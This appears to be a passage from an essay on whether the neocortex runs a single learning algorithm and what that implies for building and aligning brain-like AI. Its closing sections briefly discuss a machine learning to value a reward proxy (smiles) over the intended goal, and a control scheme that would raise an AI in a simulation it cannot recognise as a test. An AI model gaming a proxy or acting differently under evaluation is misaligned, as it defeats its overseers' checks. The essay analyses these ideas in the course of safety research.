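In 1963, Hubel and Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of very young kittens that preferred edges at particular angles, even though the kittens had never seen patterns. Thirty years later, Barbara Chapman and Michael Stryker used a drug to silence activity in the visual cortex of ferrets, and its cells did not develop normal selectivity. Closing the ferrets' eyelids had a milder effect. Some selectivity can therefore develop without sight, but normal selectivity requires neural activity.

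In humans, scalp recordings first show orientation-selective responses in the visual cortex about six weeks after birth, according to Blumberg and Adolph. Yet newborns can distinguish lines that slope in different directions. They may do this with cells in the retina or superior colliculus, some of which are also selective for orientation. Or V1 cells may be selective at birth but produce signals too weak to detect through the scalp.

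Computer models show how spontaneous activity could produce this selectivity. *Innate Visual Learning through Spontaneous Activity Patterns* (Albert, Schnabel and Field, 2008) trained an algorithm on artificial patterns with some of the statistical properties of retinal waves. The algorithm represented each pattern with a few active units, which came to prefer edges at particular angles, like cells in V1. The same algorithm could then continue to learn from natural images. In *ReWaRD* (2023), Cappell and colleagues trained convolutional networks on simulated retinal waves and also obtained features resembling those of V1.

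James Bednar and Risto Miikkulainen applied the idea to faces in *Learning Innate Face Preferences* (2003). They exposed a model of the visual system to internally generated patterns of three dots before it received any images. The model then preferred face-like drawings and photographs of faces, as newborns do. Such patterns could give the cortex itself a preference for faces at birth, without a separate template below it. But nobody has shown that the developing brain produces them.

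### Innate or learned?

If the cortex acquires a preference from its own activity before birth, whether that preference is innate depends on the definition. Spelke would call it innate if it worked the first time the infant saw a face. Byrnes would say the cortex still learned it from scratch, because a learning algorithm produced it. Elman and colleagues would not call it an innate representation, because the genome did not specify the individual synapses.

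The genome would need only 30 bits to specify the positions of three dots on a grid of 32 by 32 points, at 10 bits per dot, although it would also need to build something that produces the pattern. A learning rule could then use the pattern to adjust thousands of synapses. This would pass an innate preference through the genomic bottleneck using little genetic information, even if the wiring started out locally random.

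Blocking spontaneous activity cannot show whether the cortex learns from the pattern of that activity, because young neurons may need some activity just to develop. A better experiment would change the pattern while keeping the total amount of activity the same. If the cortex then developed a preference that matched the new pattern, it would have learned that preference from the activity. If it developed its normal preference, the preference must have come from somewhere else, such as genetically guided wiring.

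### What would prove the subcortical account wrong?

The most direct test would be to temporarily silence the visual cortex of newborn monkeys. If they no longer preferred faces but could still turn towards other things, that would be strong evidence that the preference depends on the cortex. Researchers could also stimulate the frontal areas in newborns that control eye movements in adults. If the newborns' eyes moved, that would show that the cortex can influence where they look, though not that it normally does.

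Byrnes's broader hypothesis could still be true despite both results, because the cortex might have learned the preference before birth. To refute it, researchers would have to show that the cortex produces useful behaviour that it could not have learned from the senses or from spontaneous activity. For instance, they could raise monkeys without letting them see faces, alter any prenatal activity from which the cortex might learn a face-like pattern, and then test whether the monkeys still had a preference for faces that depended on the cortex. Byrnes allows for minor exceptions, so finding an innate skill in one small region would not refute the hypothesis, but finding innate skills in several large cortical areas would.

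## What does the answer mean for building an AI that works like a brain?

If one learning algorithm runs throughout the neocortex, engineers might need to discover only that algorithm to build a machine as generally capable as a person. Several writers on AI have argued this, but cortical uniformity alone doesn't establish their conclusion, and engineers may be able to build such a machine even if the neocortex is not uniform. The dispute over innate structure matters more directly for safety, because it is hard to give a machine a goal without knowing where the machine will represent the concepts involved.

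### Four premises

The engineering argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The neocortex supplies most of what makes human intelligence general.
2. All of it runs much the same learning algorithm.
3. The algorithm is compact enough for people to discover it and write it as code.
4. With enough computing power and experience, the algorithm would produce general intelligence on a computer.

Whoever finds the algorithm could then build general intelligence mainly by scaling it up.

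Hawkins is best known for the first two premises. In his Lex Fridman Podcast interview, *Jeff Hawkins*, he said the neocortex runs on a "very repetitive algorithm", which he thinks could work with any kind of sensory or motor system.

Jacob Cannell (2015) extended the argument to the whole brain in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He described a universal learning machine as a system that starts with a rough model of the world, a measure of what to seek and a general learning procedure. He compared the cortex to a bank of general-purpose processors and the basal ganglia to a central unit that directs them. He expected general intelligence to arrive around the time artificial networks matched the brain's computing power.

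Alex Zhu, writing in 2020, treated cortical uniformity as a clue to how soon general AI might arrive. Zhu judged a general learning algorithm to be the simplest explanation of the cortex, partly because of the game of Go. The network inside the program AlphaGo Zero, choosing moves without looking ahead, had a rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the earlier program that beat the European champion 5–0. Humans did not evolve to play Go, and the same general training method also works for images and speech. This made Zhu's earlier suspicion, that the cortex holds a ready-made response for each kind of input, seem less likely. Under that view, a ferret's auditory cortex would learn to see because it contains a dormant visual program.

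Byrnes, who makes the boldest version of the argument, believes there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that large language models lack. He takes the human cortex as proof that it exists, because people invented farming, computers and rockets with a brain design that didn't evolve for any of them. He guesses a machine with the right algorithm could learn to human level on something like one gaming graphics card, using a thousandth of the computing that language models needed in 2022. He also hopes nobody finds the algorithm until safety research is much further along.

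Different evidence bears on each premise:

| Premise | Relevant evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The cortex supplies general intelligence | Size of the cortex; effects of damage | How much depends on structures below it |
| One algorithm | Comparisons of circuits and synapses; rewiring | Whether frontal and motor areas learn as sensory areas do |
| A compact algorithm | Size of the genome | How far below the genome's limit the algorithm falls |
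| It would scale | Artificial networks | Whether the cortex learns as those networks do |

The genome limits the length of the cortex's algorithm less than the word "compact" suggests. Its conserved part can hold 664 million bits, which is equivalent to 83 million characters of text, or about two million lines of code at 40 characters a line. Most of this presumably concerns other things, including the rest of the body, so the algorithm could be far shorter, but nobody has shown that it would fit on a few pages.

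### If areas differ in kind

Marcus and colleagues doubt the second premise, and their list of separate computations suggests a much longer engineering project. Seol draws a similar lesson and proposes building a machine from structurally different modules: a convolutional network for vision, a separate design for sound, a transformer for memories of events, a working-memory store and a gate modelled on the basal ganglia. Standard interfaces would connect them. He argues that engineers use transformers for nearly everything largely because transformers suit the graphics chips that AI companies already own.

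Seol's best evidence is the convolutional network. Vision transformers trained from scratch on medium-sized image datasets do worse than comparable convolutional networks, which researchers attributed to the transformer's lack of a built-in preference for local patterns. This is a good reason to match a network's architecture to its task when data are limited, but a weaker reason to think that cortical areas learn differently, since engineers train both kinds of network by backpropagation. Seol's modules could also all share one learning rule.

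Even if cortical areas learn differently, the cortex may use few enough algorithms for AI researchers to copy. In *A lightly-edited email conversation between Adam Marblestone and Holden Karnofsky* (2016), Marblestone said that even 20 or 30 basic processes would be few enough for neuroscientists to try to understand them all. He considered it most plausible that cortical areas share a way of communicating, less plausible that they share a learning rule, and least plausible that they all perform the same computation.

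Marblestone also compared cortical areas to hands and feet, which develop from related genetic programs but differ in important ways. If areas are related like this, understanding one would make the next easier. Suppose that the first algorithm takes 10 years to work out and each of 29 others takes a fraction f of that time. The total is

10 × (1 + 29f) years

The amount of work depends on how many algorithms there are and how much they share. If they have nothing in common, f is 1 and the total is 300 years. If each one after the first is a variation that takes a tenth as long, the total is 39 years.

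### Objections to Cannell's essay

One commenter objecting to Cannell's essay pointed out that brain areas specialise in the same way across people and even across species, that damage to an area can cause a lasting and specific disability, and that some newborn mammals can already do complicated things. Cannell replied that damage would also destroy skills a general learner had acquired, and that the brainstem can produce behaviour at birth.

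The same reader then asked why the layout of the cortex is so consistent. The units of an artificial network specialise differently each time engineers train it from new random weights. Cannell answered that position matters in a brain because signals take time to travel and fibres take up space. Each function therefore has a best location, and V1 becomes visual because visual signals arrive there. Evidence on word areas and on language after strokes has since made this answer more convincing, though it requires a good deal of innate long-distance wiring.

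Cannell was less convincing when he called the rewiring evidence "decisive" against complex innate circuits in the cortex. Besides the ferrets, he cited blind people who use visual cortex to interpret echoes, and devices that turn camera images into touch on the tongue. All of these cases replace one kind of sensory signal with another. A reader suggested that sensory areas might be interchangeable with each other but not with motor areas, and asked whether motor cortex had ever taken on a sensory job. Cannell could not name a definite case. Another reader noted that refuting the most extreme theory of evolved modules does not establish universal learning, because the cortex might combine general plasticity with strong innate biases.

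Engineers need to know what a system can learn in a reasonable time from the experience available, and they can't infer this from whether it is a "universal" learner. Cannell compared a universal learner to a computer, which can in principle run any program given enough time and memory. An old computer is still universal in this sense even if it can't finish a calculation within a human lifetime. By the same reasoning, no failure to learn could show that the cortex isn't a universal learner.

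### Why uniformity is neither necessary nor sufficient

Engineers could build a generally intelligent machine even if the cortex runs many algorithms. They could copy them all, or find a design that borrows little from the brain, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. If the cortex runs only one algorithm, copying it would take less work, but other designs would still be possible.

Nor would possession of the cortex's algorithm guarantee success. The algorithm would also need:

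- Teaching signals: The simulated chicks described earlier had the same views as real chicks, but few learned to recognise their object, perhaps because their rewards favoured novelty.
- A body or a substitute for one: An infant learns what happens when it pushes, drops or chews something. A system that only watches recordings cannot choose its own experiments.
- An upbringing: People had modern brains for many thousands of years before anyone wrote or farmed. Deaf children with little access to language early in life can have lasting trouble with grammar, although their cortex presumably started with the usual algorithm.

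Byrnes accepts the need for teaching signals, which in his theory come from the hypothalamus and brainstem. A commenter on his argument who had modelled the basal ganglia went further, suggesting that today's language models already do roughly what the cortex does and mostly lack the equivalent of these deeper structures. If so, finding the cortex's algorithm would advance AI less than Byrnes expects. The question remains open because nobody can yet run the cortex's algorithm on a computer and compare it with a language model.

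### What current AI adds

Transformers now learn text, images, sound and robot control with few changes to their design. Engineers first convert each kind of input into a sequence. A vision transformer, for instance, cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 patches and processes them much as a language model processes pieces of words.

These systems also reason well about abstract problems. In 2025 Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, as an example of how a simple answer can elude researchers for a long time. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with the company's language model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The community behind the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof as correct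 in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Byrnes's own test of general intelligence requires an AI to found a company and build it up to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. The proof doesn't meet that test, but it makes it much harder to argue that language models lack what difficult reasoning requires.

This progress supports a general form of the fourth premise, that simple learning procedures can reach very high ability when engineers scale them up. That makes it more likely that evolution could have found such a procedure too, but it is much weaker evidence that evolution did. The science historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine, in *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all". Seol makes the related point that the spread of transformers shows engineers converging on one design, not that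 sight, hearing and language need the same internal structure.

A design's success is also poor evidence that the brain uses it. Several alternatives to the transformer, including Mamba and RWKV, have roughly matched its performance. Many different learners can reach similar results from the same data, as the five algorithms that reproduced early sensory responses did.

Language models also have help that the first humans' cortex lacked. They learn from an enormous written record of what people have already worked out, and engineers choose the tasks they practise on. Their abilities show what a general learner can achieve with this help, but not that one could have produced the written record from nothing, as humanity did.

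### The gap in data

Large language models train on trillions of words, while a child hears at most about 60 million by the age of five. Even a model trained on one trillion words gets about 17,000 times as many as the child, and 5,000 times as many as a person who hears 10 million words a year until the age of 20.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the models also learn law, programming and dozens of languages from those words. The BabyLM results showed that models can learn a good deal of grammar from much smaller training sets. People also bring earlier learning to most tasks. When a critic of Cannell's essay complained that AI systems needed days of continuous play to master Atari games, Cannell replied that human players already have years of practice at seeing and moving.

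A large gap probably remains after these allowances. Byrnes attributes it to a better learning algorithm in the cortex. Supporters of innate structure can say that evolution has already done part of the learning. A third possibility is that children learn more per word because they can see what people are talking about, ask questions and act. The gap alone is not evidence for any one of these explanations over the others. Researchers could help distinguish them by giving one network a better learning algorithm, another a set of innate biases and a third a child's opportunities to act, then comparing how much data each needs to reach the same ability.

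### Attaching a goal to a learned concept

Suppose programmers want a machine to care about helping people. If the machine starts with random weights, it has no concept of a person or help when they write its code. It will form these concepts during training, but the programmers cannot know in advance which parts of the network will represent them.

A small network shows why. Let two middle units have activities h₁ and h₂, and let the output be

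y = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂

Swapping the two units, along with all their connections, leaves the output unchanged. Training therefore doesn't favor either arrangement, and the random starting weights determine which unit learns what. With 20 such units, there are about 2.4 quintillion equivalent arrangements. If the programmers write "increase the activity of unit 1", that unit might represent a person being helped in one training run and a door opening in the next. A real network may also spread a concept over thousands of units.

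Byrnes points out that the same problem applies to genes. Natural selection favours animals that leave many descendants. But some people never form the concept of having descendants, and a gene cannot attach a desire to that concept if it cannot specify which neurons will represent it.

The brain's layout is consistent enough that genes could connect a reward circuit to the region that responds to faces. That region is in much the same place in most people, even in people born blind. But it responds to many kinds of faces, so a connection to all of it would not single out one's own child. For an idea such as fairness, nobody knows of a location that would be even this useful.

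Genes can use signals whose source is fixed, such as those from taste buds, pain receptors or the retina. An imprinting chick, for example, starts with a crude attraction to certain objects and ends up attached to a particular one, which is usually its mother but can be a person or a set of red balls. A programmer who rewards a machine for making people smile takes the same risk, because the machine may learn to value smiles rather than people's happiness.

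Programmers could instead find the concept after training, by showing the network pictures of trees and attaching the goal to the units that respond most. But those units might respond to anything green and outdoors. Researchers have become better at identifying concepts in trained networks, but Byrnes doubts that this will be enough for a brain-like machine, which would hold millions of concepts and keep changing them as it learned.

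Cannell proposed controlling what the machine experiences. Designers would raise it in a virtual world without computers, where it would not know it was in a simulation, and move it to more realistic worlds only if it behaved well. He acknowledged that this would not solve the problem of how it acquires good values. The plan is also a poor fit for today's language models, because their training text contains a lot about computers, simulations and AI tests.

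These difficulties come from starting without the relevant concepts and don't depend on cortical uniformity. A designer would face them even with fifty thousand different learning algorithms if each started that way, as any artificial network trained from random weights already does.

### What innate concepts would change

If the cortex contained an innate concept of a person, always represented by the same cells, genes could connect motives to those cells directly. Engineers who understood this arrangement could copy it by giving a machine a fixed representation of people and attaching a goal to it before training. They could try this even if evolution never produced such an arrangement, because a programmer can set weights by hand.

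The innate knowledge that has good evidence behind it would help only a little. A template of three dark blobs can direct attention to faces, and a preference for things that move by themselves can pick out animals, but neither distinguishes helping someone from deceiving them. Spelke's core systems for agents and social beings come closer, though it is not known whether the cortex holds them. A fixed concept might also stop fitting as the machine learned more. People still love their dogs after learning that dogs are made of cells. A machine would likewise have to connect its original concept of a person to everything it later learned about people.
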